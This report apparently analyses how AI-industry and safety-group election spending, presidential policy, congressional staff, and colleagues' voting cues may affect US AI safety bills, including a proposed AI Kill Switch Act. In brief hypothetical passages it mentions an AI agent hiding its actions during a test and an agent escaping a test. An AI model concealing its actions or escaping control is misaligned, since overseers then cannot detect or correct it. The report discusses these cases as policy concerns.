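Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The networks disagree most about preemption. The main figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the figures for the smaller Guardrails Alliance come from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

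| Network | Main backers | Aim | Spending in the 2026 campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light national rules in place of state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other safety advocates | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
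| Guardrails Alliance | Not named in the reports | Defeat candidates the AI industry supports | More than $2 million against two candidates | Both lost |

Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, many of whom were running in safe seats. Industry-backed candidates did badly where the outcome was in doubt. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency committees, counted together, had been on the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. In South Carolina, Republican Senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million in support from two pro-industry committees, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

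Leading the Future spent $8 million in a New York Democratic primary to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. He lost even though Public First, a pro-safety group, spent $15 million to help him. Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the spending, so this race can't show what either sum achieved.

The money could also influence members who never become a target. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Her claim is plausible, but deterrence is hard to measure because its effects include bills that members decide not to introduce. Leading the Future did hope to affect policy as well as win friendly seats. UA.News reported that it spent $27.38 million on primaries partly because it thought the money would shape candidates'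 approach to AI.

The threat of election spending probably frightened members less after November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brockman had already backed out in September of giving another $25 million, and that both large networks largely stayed out of general elections. But Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and a member in a safe seat who fears only a primary has little reason to be reassured by what happened in South Carolina.

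Some of the largest donations are hard to connect to AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These donors also have opinions about taxes and immigration, and a Republican who benefits from their gifts may never hear from them about superintelligence.

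### What a donation buys

Comparing donations with votes can't show whether the money changed anything, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoids this problem by reporting a randomized experiment on access. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random subset of the offices that the visitors were donors, and the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors.

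The experiment shows that being known as a donor helps someone get a meeting with a decision-maker, but not that the meetings changed any votes. A chief of staff may listen to a donor and then recommend the opposite of what the donor wanted. The visitors were also ordinary donors, so the result can't be used to estimate what a company gets for $50 million.

Access to members may still matter more for AI than for an issue such as abortion, on which almost every member already has a firm position. Someone who is the first to explain the risk of losing control of AI to an undecided member may shape how that member thinks about it. Both sides of the AI debate now have donors who can get a meeting with a member, while a scientist or worried constituent who hasn't donated is more likely to meet a junior aide.

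### The president and his party

Trump removed federal AI rules before Congress had written any of its own. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. That December, in an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

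In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for AI legislation. It called for protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, according to the Associated Press. Preventing loss of control of AI was not among these goals. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has also encouraged the industry to police itself. Republicans who don't want to vote for mandatory audits can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits.

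Speaker Mike Johnson makes the same case for self-policing, and like Trump he cites the race with China. But Republicans were citing that race in the 2023 hearings, so Trump probably strengthened a position that many of them already held. His AI plan has also made it politically easier for Republicans who want safety research, such as Nathaniel Moran, to support it.

Data centers made it politically riskier to support the president. In the AP-NORC poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described him defending the industry as local opposition grew. Senator Josh Hawley had voiced concern about the spread of data centers and rising electricity rates a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). Other Republicans changed their positions later. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had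 promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new permits. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, also changed his position.

Both lost, as did Husted, whom the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned about data centers. Republicans were in trouble for many reasons, so these defeats don't show that voters punished the candidates mainly for AI. Trump's approval stood at 38 percent in early exit polls, and about six in ten voters said he was a factor in their vote for the House.

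Members of Congress have broken with Trump most clearly over selling chips to China. His administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues reported that Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

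Matsusaka's findings would lead you to expect this. Republicans who had warned about China for years held to that view when the president's policy went against it. Republicans could also draw on a long-held belief in states' rights when the Senate voted almost unanimously in July 2025 to drop an administration-backed block on state AI laws. Neither case shows that they would defy him over an off switch, an issue on which most Republicans have no such long-held belief. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press, but Trump hasn't yet had to decide whether to veto one.

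### When the pressures conflict

A Democrat has the easier choice. Her voters want more regulation, she loses nothing by annoying Trump, and if the industry pays for ads against her, Public First may pay for ads in her defense. These pressures help explain why Democrats expect to pass some AI legislation in 2027. They don't help her choose between independent audits, an off switch and a ban, because most voters have never compared the three.

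Republican members whose voters dislike data centers face opposing pressure from the president and many of the party's largest donors. They can avoid choosing between the two sides by voting to hold down electricity costs, which their voters want and Trump's own framework recommends. That vote would also let them tell constituents they had acted on AI without taking a position on its most serious dangers, so advocates for addressing those dangers could easily mistake them for allies.

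The election may also have left Trump with more influence over the Republicans who remain. Many of those who lost held competitive seats, so the 173 Republicans in the next House probably come from safer districts on average, where they are more likely to lose a primary than to lose to a Democrat. Most Republican voters who identify with Trump's MAGA movement said they had voted to support him, while most other Republican voters said he was not a factor. A member therefore has more to fear from crossing him if MAGA voters dominate her primary.

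For a Republican senator, the risk of backing an AI safety bill depends on how many colleagues join her. If Trump is willing to sign the bill, she and three other Republicans are enough to end debate, provided every Democrat agrees. If he vetoes it, a much larger group of Republicans in both chambers would have to vote to override him. A senator who moved first and was joined by only three others would then have angered the president without getting a law.

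## Congressional staff: what they think and what they pass on

A senator rarely studies a bill by herself before voting on it. Her aides tell her what it would do, what people in her state think of it and which groups support it. If they get any of this wrong, their mistake may change how she votes.

### From the inbox to a recommendation

Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, according to written testimony by Noveck (2025). That averages more than 400 a day for each of the 535 members. A House member can have at most 18 full-time, permanent aides, who also have much other work to do.

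Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, interviewed 18 senior aides about how their offices handle calls, emails and letters. Offices generally log each one in a database that shows how many people contacted the office about each subject and which side they took. At weekly meetings, aides tell the member which subjects came up most. The chief of staff or the legislative director, the two most senior policy aides, normally recommends how to vote on a bill and often takes these totals into account.

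What a visitor says in a meeting may pass through two staff members before it reaches the member of Congress. A legislative assistant, who works under the legislative director, usually meets people who want to talk about AI and writes the first memo. Suppose a researcher tells the assistant that an AI agent hid its actions during a test, that nobody knows how often this happens, and that an off switch would be useless if people noticed too late. The memo may include all of this. But the legislative director has to weigh it alongside constituents' mail, the cost of the bill and the party leaders' position, and may tell the member only that experts worry about deceptive AI, leaving out the researcher's doubts about the off switch.

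Counting messages loses detail too. Emails that ask for a yes vote on the AI Kill Switch Act are easy to count, but an email from someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI and doesn't name a bill could end up in the same category as a complaint about a data center.

Members sometimes give their aides very little guidance at the start. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, hears from aides whose instructions amount to "my boss wants to do something on AI", according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Such an aide has considerable freedom to choose which danger the member will work on.

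Committee aides, who work on a bill's wording rather than on one member's vote, have more time to learn a subject. But there are about 40 percent fewer of them than in 1980, according to Noveck.

Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, studied House offices from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills. Committee chairs and the newest members seemed to benefit most. Effective members may find it easier to keep good staff, so staff experience may not explain the whole difference. Still, Democrats who become chairs in January, and the party's many newcomers, would have good reason to hire people who already know AI policy.

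### How far aides misjudge voters

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. More than 80 percent said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. The researchers asked the aides to guess what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates based on large public surveys.

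Aides were poor at guessing their constituents' views. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The gap between the errors of aides who favored a policy and those who opposed it ranged from 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy.

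Neither long service in Congress nor a close election made aides much more accurate. The researchers estimated that aides who expected their boss to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points on background checks.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors than those who relied more on unions, environmental groups and other mass-membership organizations. Errors were also larger in offices whose members got more of their campaign money from the industries affected by a policy. The contacts may not have caused the errors, because an aide may seek out groups that share her view of the district. Most of the business groups also took conservative positions, so the researchers couldn't separate the influence of money from that of ideology.

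An experiment within the survey gives better evidence about letters. The researchers asked aides to imagine that 2, 20 or 200 letters had arrived about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each percentage is based on only 17 to 36 aides, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

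If aides treat letters about AI the same way, an AI safety group that organizes hundreds of emails may accomplish less than it hopes, while workers at a local data center could write far fewer letters and still seem to represent the district. However, the survey didn't cover AI, and fewer than one in ten invited aides took part.

A second experiment tested whether contact with donors changes aides' own opinions. About 45 percent of aides appeared to have developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had donated to their member. Because aides may not admit this, the researchers gave half of them a list of four possible sources of a new perspective and the other half the same list plus donors, and asked only how many applied. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the 45 percent estimate. With so few respondents, the true share could be close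 to zero or close to 100 percent.

### What aides told pollsters about AI

Two regular surveys have asked aides about AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* is an online survey of senior aides, including chiefs of staff, legislative directors and press secretaries. CNCT's Capitol Pulse also covers more junior aides. *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, HillFaith's column about congressional aides, has published some of the Capitol Pulse results.

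| Survey | Question | All aides | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvass, 2024 (Punchbowl News) | Is Congress likely to pass legislation on AI regulation this year? | 13% yes | 16% | 11% |
| Canvass, 2024 (Punchbowl News) | Is it important to your member that this Congress prioritizes legislation to mitigate the potential risks of AI development? | 63% yes | 71% | 55% |
| Capitol Pulse, reported February 2026 (HillFaith) | Who should regulate AI? | 57% for a mix of federal and state rules | 57% | 57.5% |
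| Canvass, 6–24 April 2026 (Punchbowl News) | Is a federal AI framework likely to pass the 119th Congress? | 11% yes | 5% | 18% |

The two low figures, 13 and 11 percent, reflect aides' pessimism about Congress and are little evidence of how they see AI. In 2024 most aides said their members considered AI legislation important, but only 13 percent expected any to pass. The drop to 11 percent by 2026 is not meaningful, partly because one question covered a single year and the other a whole Congress.

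The samples were probably small too. Punchbowl's published April results don't include a sample size, but Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans. If the April survey was about the same size, only about two Democrats and eight Republicans expected a federal framework. Republicans may have been more hopeful because their party controlled Congress and the White House wanted a national law.

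Punchbowl doesn't appear to have published a Canvass result on AI since September 2026, so it is unclear whether that month's warnings or the Democratic victory in November changed aides' expectations. The April question also covered only the Congress that ends on 3 January.

Only 37 percent of aides in the Capitol Pulse survey favored the purely federal regulation that Trump wanted. Most chose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). The wording may explain some of this rare apparent agreement between the parties, since few people would object to something reasonable and aides may disagree about what it includes. One aide could want a strict federal law that lets states go further, while another could want a federal ceiling with an exception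 for child safety. HillFaith also gives no sample size or survey dates.

In another Capitol Pulse survey, 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides said that government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI, according to HillFaith. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), by the consulting firm Penta, reports that federal policymakers and senior staff named AI more often than any other area as needing additional federal regulation. That survey covered the administration as well as Congress.

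None of these published questions mentions extinction or loss of control. The 2024 question about "potential risks" comes closest, but an aide could have answered yes because her member was worried about fake videos or lost jobs.

### The nearest measure of fear about losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, did ask about loss of control, but most of its respondents were not congressional aides. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of those who had served in the US government, 17 percent had worked in Congress as a member, an aide or an employee of a support agency. That is about 16 people, too few to represent the roughly 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill.

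The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes one of the report's authors as saying at its launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but a median of 33 percent doesn't support that.

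Many respondents apparently expected some loss of control but not a disaster. About a quarter saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. "Outside human control" could include an agent that escapes a test for a few days, which is much less frightening than a system nobody can ever stop.

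In the report, 61 percent of the people who gave usable answers to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. There were only 56 such people. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16 percent put both in the same range. Some in the second group might have thought the risk was slightly below their limit, so 45 percent is the safer figure.

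The institute recruited people through professional contacts and their recommendations, which probably attracted people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so opinions may have changed since.

Even this group worried more about misuse. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security, while 39 percent chose people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. An aide with a similar outlook would probably pay more attention to a briefing on AI-designed weapons than to one on runaway AI.

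### Technical advice and who pays for it

Several respondents complained that officials knew too little about AI to check what companies told them. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its* (2026) reported that Senate aides can use three chatbots at work, but not agents such as Claude Code, which carry out tasks on their own. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told NPR that lawmakers were writing rules for technology that in many cases they had never used. The Senate has a real security concern, because an agent with access to an office's files could leak them. But the restriction also means that aides can advise on proposals such as an off switch for AI agents without having used an agent at work.

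Some aides also use AI to learn about policy. In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress and the executive branch, 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*).

Companies are eager to advise staff. Transformer reported that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million. An aide who can't judge a technical claim may have to rely on a company's briefing about its own products.

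Outside organizations offer to fill the gap with technology fellows, experts who work in government temporarily. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right.

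The argument for fellows is that they know which questions to ask and can tell when someone is presenting a political claim as a technical one. They can also do this every day, while an expert witness answers questions for one morning. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, sees the programs as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government.

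Critics say that the programs too often have links to the technology industry, and that fellows may therefore bring their funders' views into a congressional office. A funder can influence fellows without giving orders, by choosing people who already agree with it, deciding what their training covers, or seeming like a good future employer. The same concern applies to a foundation that fears human extinction from AI, whose fellows might give that danger more space in a memo than other experts would.

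But an office without a fellow may hear mostly from lobbyists, whose employers also have a stake in the law. Senior aides can also limit a fellow's influence by rewriting or ignoring her memos. The risk of bias is greatest when nobody else in the office knows enough to notice what the fellow left out. Researchers could measure any bias by comparing the memos and bills of similar offices with and without fellows from a given program.

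Kosar asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Congress used to have its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of 12 legislators. Congress abolished the office in 1995. Max Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a technology assessment team, which Kosar calls "better than nothing". The team has since grown to more than 100 people.

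Zach Graves, who worked with him on an earlier proposal, estimates that an equivalent of the old office would cost about $100 million a year. That is a tiny part of federal spending, but voters often think Congress already has too many staff. A new office would make aides less dependent on outside funders, though it couldn't replace a fellow who is present when the legislative director decides what to tell the member.

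## How a position spreads from one member to others

Before a vote, a member often wants to know how a colleague she trusts will vote. Political scientists call it cue-taking when she follows a colleague who knows the subject better than she does. They began studying it in the 1960s by interviewing members and have since tried to measure it, but none of the main studies is about AI.

### Kingdon's account of a vote

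In 1969 the political scientist John Kingdon asked House members why they had voted as they did, as soon as he could after each vote. His questions covered 15 issues in foreign policy, economics, social welfare and civil rights. *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, Kingdon's book first published in 1973, describes how a member deciding how to vote considers the easy questions first.

A member deciding how to vote first asks whether the bill is controversial. If almost everyone in the chamber or in her party agrees on it, she votes with them. The political scientist Christian Fong explains in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (2020) that what is right for most members is probably right for her too.

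If members disagree about a bill, a member looks at what the people whose opinions matter to her want. Kingdon considered the influence of constituents, fellow members, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the administration, staff, and the media. A dairy farmers' group may matter a great deal to a member from Wisconsin and not at all to one from Manhattan. If everyone who matters to a member wants her to vote the same way, she does, even on a bill that divides the country.

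If the people a member listens to want different things, she considers her own goals. Members mainly want to satisfy their voters, keep their influence in Washington and make good policy. She votes for whichever of these goals is at stake, and if two conflict, she decides which matters more.

According to the interviews, party leaders, senior committee members and the executive branch had surprisingly little influence on how members voted. Haston (1974), in *Book Reviews: Congressmen's Voting Decisions*, pointed out that this finding holds only if members answered truthfully. A member might rather say she took a friend's advice than admit that a party leader pressed her. The parties were also less polarized in 1969, so leaders probably matter more now.

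*Voting Cues in Two State Legislatures* (1985) applied Kingdon's model to Oklahoma and Kansas, with different results. The 288 state legislators interviewed mentioned their own values more often than any other influence. Legislators may still take cues, because a member can hold firm values without knowing which vote on a technical bill would serve those values.

### An off-switch bill, step by step

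Suppose Ted Lieu reintroduces the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran in 2027, and it reaches the House floor. An Ohio Republican who has never spoken about AI has to vote on it.

If the leaders of both parties support the bill and the White House doesn't object, she can stop at the first question. She votes yes with nearly everyone else, perhaps without reading the bill.

Suppose instead that President Trump opposes the bill. Her legislative director tells her that constituents call about a data center but never about off switches, and he thinks they would accept either vote. Her party's leader has asked Republicans to vote no. Moran, whose bills she has often cosponsored, tells her that the bill would let companies develop AI quickly and still stop a system that went wrong.

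The people who matter to the member now disagree, so she considers her own goals. Her voters leave her free to choose. Voting no would protect her standing with the president and her party's leader. She is less sure whether it would also be good policy, because she has no settled opinion about AI.

At this point, Moran could give her a new reason to vote yes by persuading her that the bill is good policy, though she may still decide that opposing the president would do her too much harm. Kingdon's steps show where a colleague could influence her, but they don't predict how she will vote.

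### Matthews and Stimson on whom members follow

Donald Matthews and James Stimson also interviewed House members in 1969. Their book *Yeas and Nays* (1975) starts from the problem that members vote on far more subjects than they can study. A member can instead find a colleague who knows the subject and wants roughly what she wants. From his vote, she can infer how she would probably vote if she had studied the bill herself.

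A member who takes a voting cue from a colleague needs him to understand the bill and share her aims. An environmentalist may understand an energy bill perfectly, but his vote is of little use to a pro-business conservative who judges it by different standards. The member also has to trust her colleague to tell her about the bill's drawbacks. A good cue-giver knows the politics as well, including how interest groups, voters and other members are likely to react.

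The quickest cue is a vote that a colleague has already cast. *Examining Legislative Cue-Taking in the US Senate* (Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey, 2015) reports an example from a Senate aide. When agriculture bills came up, Republican senators would walk into the chamber and ask, "How did Conrad vote?" They meant Conrad Burns of Montana, whom they considered the expert.

Matthews and Stimson expected members to rely most on cues from colleagues when legislation was new, complex or outside the usual ideological disputes. On a familiar issue such as abortion, a member already knows her position and doesn't need a colleague's guidance.

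Legislators reported that cues from colleagues affected 40 percent of votes in Kingdon's study and 75 percent in Matthews and Stimson's, according to Zelizer's doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018). Colleagues may have changed fewer votes than these figures suggest, because a member who asks a friend and hears what she already thought has taken a cue but would have voted the same way without it.

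### Friends who would have agreed anyway

The main objection to this research is homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. Two Republicans from neighboring farm districts may become friends because they have the same politics and the same kind of voters. They will vote alike even if they never discuss a bill, so a researcher who treats their matching votes as evidence of influence may be wrong.

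Two well-known studies tried to address this and reached different conclusions. Seth Masket found in 2008 that cues between legislators who shared a desk affected about 10 percent of votes. In a 2012 study, Jon Rogowski and Betsy Sinclair used the random assignment of office space in Congress and found no sign that members with nearby offices substantially influenced each other's positions.

The random assignment made Rogowski and Sinclair's evidence less vulnerable to bias from homophily, because members had not chosen their neighbors. It may also have removed the relationships through which members take cues from each other. A member has no reason to take advice on AI from a stranger across the hall. Deskmates sit together during debates and votes, so they have more chances to discuss the bill. Both results could therefore be right if members follow colleagues they trust but not those who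 merely work nearby.

In another test, Alexander Coppock reanalyzed the New Mexico experiment in which Butler and Nickerson gave some legislators the results of a poll of their districts. He checked whether the information had also affected ideologically similar colleagues who hadn't received it, and found no consequential effect. But legislators with similar voting records may hardly know each other.

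Colleagues who trust each other are often similar, so their agreement isn't necessarily evidence of influence. Christian Fong and Adam Zelizer each addressed this problem by studying what happened in existing friendships when one friend learned something new.

### What happens when a trusted colleague joins a committee

Fong tested whether members take cues from colleagues by studying committee appointments made in the middle of a Congress. These happen when someone dies, resigns or moves to another committee, so their timing has little to do with elections or a change of majority. A member who joins the energy committee attends its hearings and soon knows more about energy than most of the chamber. If colleagues take cues from him, they should start to vote with him more often on energy bills.

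To identify colleagues who were likely to trust the new expert, Fong counted a member as connected to the expert if she had cosponsored at least ten of the expert's bills over the previous three Congresses, or five if they belonged to different parties. His data covered 289 appointments in the House and Senate between 1979 and 2015, with about 152,000 observations of pairs. Only 3.3 percent of the pairs met this test.

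Leaving out the subscripts for members, committees and years, his equation is:

y₂ − y₁ = γE + ωC + δ(E × C) + βZ + ε

Here y₁ is the share of votes on the committee's bills in which the two members agreed during the Congress before the appointment, and y₂ is the same share in the Congress after it. E equals 1 if one of them joined the committee between the two Congresses, and 0 if not. C equals 1 if the two were connected. Z stands for other things that could affect the change, such as their parties, and ε is the part of the change left unexplained. The Greek letters in front of E, C and Z are the effect sizes, which Fong estimated from the data.

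The important quantity is δ, the extra change in agreement when a member gains a new expert she is connected to. As an invented example, suppose connected pairs agree 5 points more often after an appointment, while similar connected pairs without an appointment agree 1 point more often. The appointment seems to have added 4 points for connected pairs. If it also added 1 point among members with no connection to the new expert, perhaps because his own votes changed, then δ is 4 − 1 = 3 points.

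Fong used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing each pair with itself over time and with a similar pair matched by party, earlier agreement and cosponsorship. The first comparison removes any similarity that stays the same over time, such as a shared ideology, and the second removes changes that affect both pairs, such as growing polarization. The method still assumes that the matched pairs would have changed in the same way without the appointment. Fong tested this assumption by pretending that each appointment had happened two Congresses earlier, and found no significant effect.

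The estimated increase in agreement between connected pairs was 2.9 percentage points. These pairs had agreed on 73.5 percent of votes before the appointment, so agreement did not have much room to rise. The increase amounted to about 3.9 changed votes per Congress for each new expert.

To estimate the total effect of cue-taking, Fong counted the committee seats held by a member's connected colleagues, excluding committees the member also served on. The average was 45.6 seats. He multiplied that by the number of votes each seat changed, which gave about 176 of the roughly 945 votes in a Congress. He concluded that cue-taking accounts for 18.4 percent of all voting decisions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 31.5 percent.

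The total is less certain than the 2.9 points, because it assumes that every connected colleague on every committee changes as many votes as a newcomer does. Fong thinks this may make his estimate too low, since experienced committee members know more than newcomers. But trusted colleagues on the same committee may disagree, and then their cues could cancel out.

#### Cues from the other party

Members also took cues from experts in the other party. Agreement rose by 4.5 points when the expert and the connected colleague belonged to different parties, and by 1.4 points when they belonged to the same one. The same-party increase was not statistically significant, though it was under some other definitions of a connection.

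According to Fong, members follow opponents more than allies because they are more likely to learn something new from an opponent's vote. An ally usually votes with the party, as the member would have done anyway. Members of the same party also agreed 84 percent of the time to begin with, compared with 55 percent for members of different parties, so they had less room to move closer.

The effect appeared both before and after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995. Despite polarization, members still followed colleagues in the other party they were connected to, but they had fewer such connections after 2010. Fong's data end in 2015, so they can't show whether members have kept taking cues across party lines since then.

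#### Could it be something else?

Fong found no sign that a committee member has more influence on another member when he often cosponsors that member's bills. A larger effect would have suggested that he gets his way by pressure rather than knowledge, because he could threaten to stop cosponsoring.

Agreement could also have risen because the new expert changed how they voted. To check, Fong looked for someone who had been on the committee throughout and had voted with the new expert at least 90 percent of the time. The new expert's connected colleagues began to vote more often with this longtime member too. The longtime member had no reason to react to the appointment, so the colleagues must have changed their own votes.

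Agreement between members and their friends didn't fall significantly when the members left their committees. This suggests that the agreement didn't arise just because members steered their committees toward bills their friends already liked, since they would lose that power on leaving. So after Ted Cruz and Jay Obernolte lose their chairs in January, Republicans who trust their judgment on AI may still follow it.

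This kind of influence is concentrated in relatively few people. Twenty percent of legislators received 67 percent of the connections, and 35 percent received none. The members with the most connections are the most likely to be opinion leaders, whose positions others tend to follow. A member who worries a lot about AI but whose bills nobody cosponsors may persuade few others.

### Zelizer's experiments with briefings

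Fong had to rely on committee seats opening, but Zelizer could decide who learned what, because leaders of a state legislature he has not named let him run two experiments there. The main figures here come from his dissertation. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) is the published article on the same experiments.

An aide to the legislature's veterans caucus met with legislators one at a time to explain a bill and left them a short report on what it would change and cost. The first experiment included 76 legislators and the second 81. Each experiment covered 16 veterans bills, and Zelizer randomly chose four of them for each briefed legislator to hear about.

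Most legislators shared a suite of offices with one or two others, usually friends they had chosen from the same party and a similar district. Such friends may vote alike anyway, which would be a serious problem for a study that only compared their votes. In this study, chance decided whether a legislator's suitemate was briefed on a particular bill, so if the legislator became more likely to support the bill after the briefing, their friendship alone couldn't explain it.

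Zelizer measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill, not how they voted. When nobody in their office suite was briefed, legislators cosponsored 10.4 percent of the time. Briefing only the legislator raised this rate by 4.5 percentage points, briefing only a suitemate raised it by 3.5 points, and briefing both raised it by 11.8 points. These estimates adjust for each bill's popularity and each legislator's habits.

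The effect on a suitemate was therefore almost 80 percent as large as the effect on the person who heard the briefing. The 11.8-point effect is larger than the other two combined, which suggests that the two sources reinforce each other when someone hears about a bill from both an aide and a friend. The evidence for this is borderline, because chance would produce a figure that high about 5 percent of the time even if the effects simply added up.

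Cues from colleagues took effect late in the session, which lasted about 14 weeks. The briefings ran from the fifth to the eighth week. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Zelizer reports that they began to affect attendees around week 8 or 9, but attendees' suitemates only around week 10 or even 12. Cues raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor and by almost nothing on bills that died in committee. Once legislators had to take a position, they seem to have asked their friends or noticed what their friends were doing.

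If Congress works the same way, many members who have said nothing about an off switch may not look for a cue until a vote is near, so their silence in December is weak evidence of how they would vote in the spring.

#### The aide and the advocate

In the second experiment, an advocate for a veterans' group briefed some legislators instead of the caucus aide. *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (Zelizer 2018) reports the comparison. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of contact added to cosponsorship, with standard errors in parentheses. As a rough guide, an estimate should be about twice its standard error before you can be confident that it isn't due to chance.

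| Contact | Without covariates | With covariates for bills and legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing by the aide | 16.7 (4.8) | 4.4 (3.7) |
| Suitemate briefed by the aide | 18.0 (4.4) | 6.4 (3.0) |
| Briefing by the advocate | 1.4 (4.9) | 0.7 (3.6) |
| Suitemate briefed by the advocate | 5.8 (4.5) | 4.4 (3.0) |

In the first column, the aide looks about 12 times as persuasive as the advocate. Much of that difference arose because the random draw happened to give the aide more of the bills that legislators would have cosponsored anyway. The second column corrects for this with covariates, which adjust for the particular bill and legislator. The aide still appears more persuasive, but the aide's group had only 29 legislators, and the estimates are too uncertain to show that legislators trusted staff more than a lobbyist.

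The supplement also slightly weakens the case for cues. In the first experiment alone, briefing only the suitemate had an estimated effect of zero on cosponsorship. Briefing only the legislator raised it by 4.3 points and briefing both raised it by 10.5, so briefing the suitemate made a difference only when the legislator was also briefed. The separate effect of cues in the combined results comes mainly from the second experiment, which had the unlucky draw.

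#### Who responded to information

In the first experiment, the briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored the sponsor's other bills, and almost none on those who rarely did. The information seems to have helped likely supporters decide but done little to win over opponents.

A briefing could also turn legislators against a bill. When one briefing described flaws in a proposal, support was about 16 points lower among legislators who heard it, and the bill passed after its sponsors fixed the flaws. Zelizer warns that he picked out this case afterwards, so it may not be typical. But a briefing that focused on the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for tests might likewise lose the bill some votes until Lieu and Moran changed the wording.

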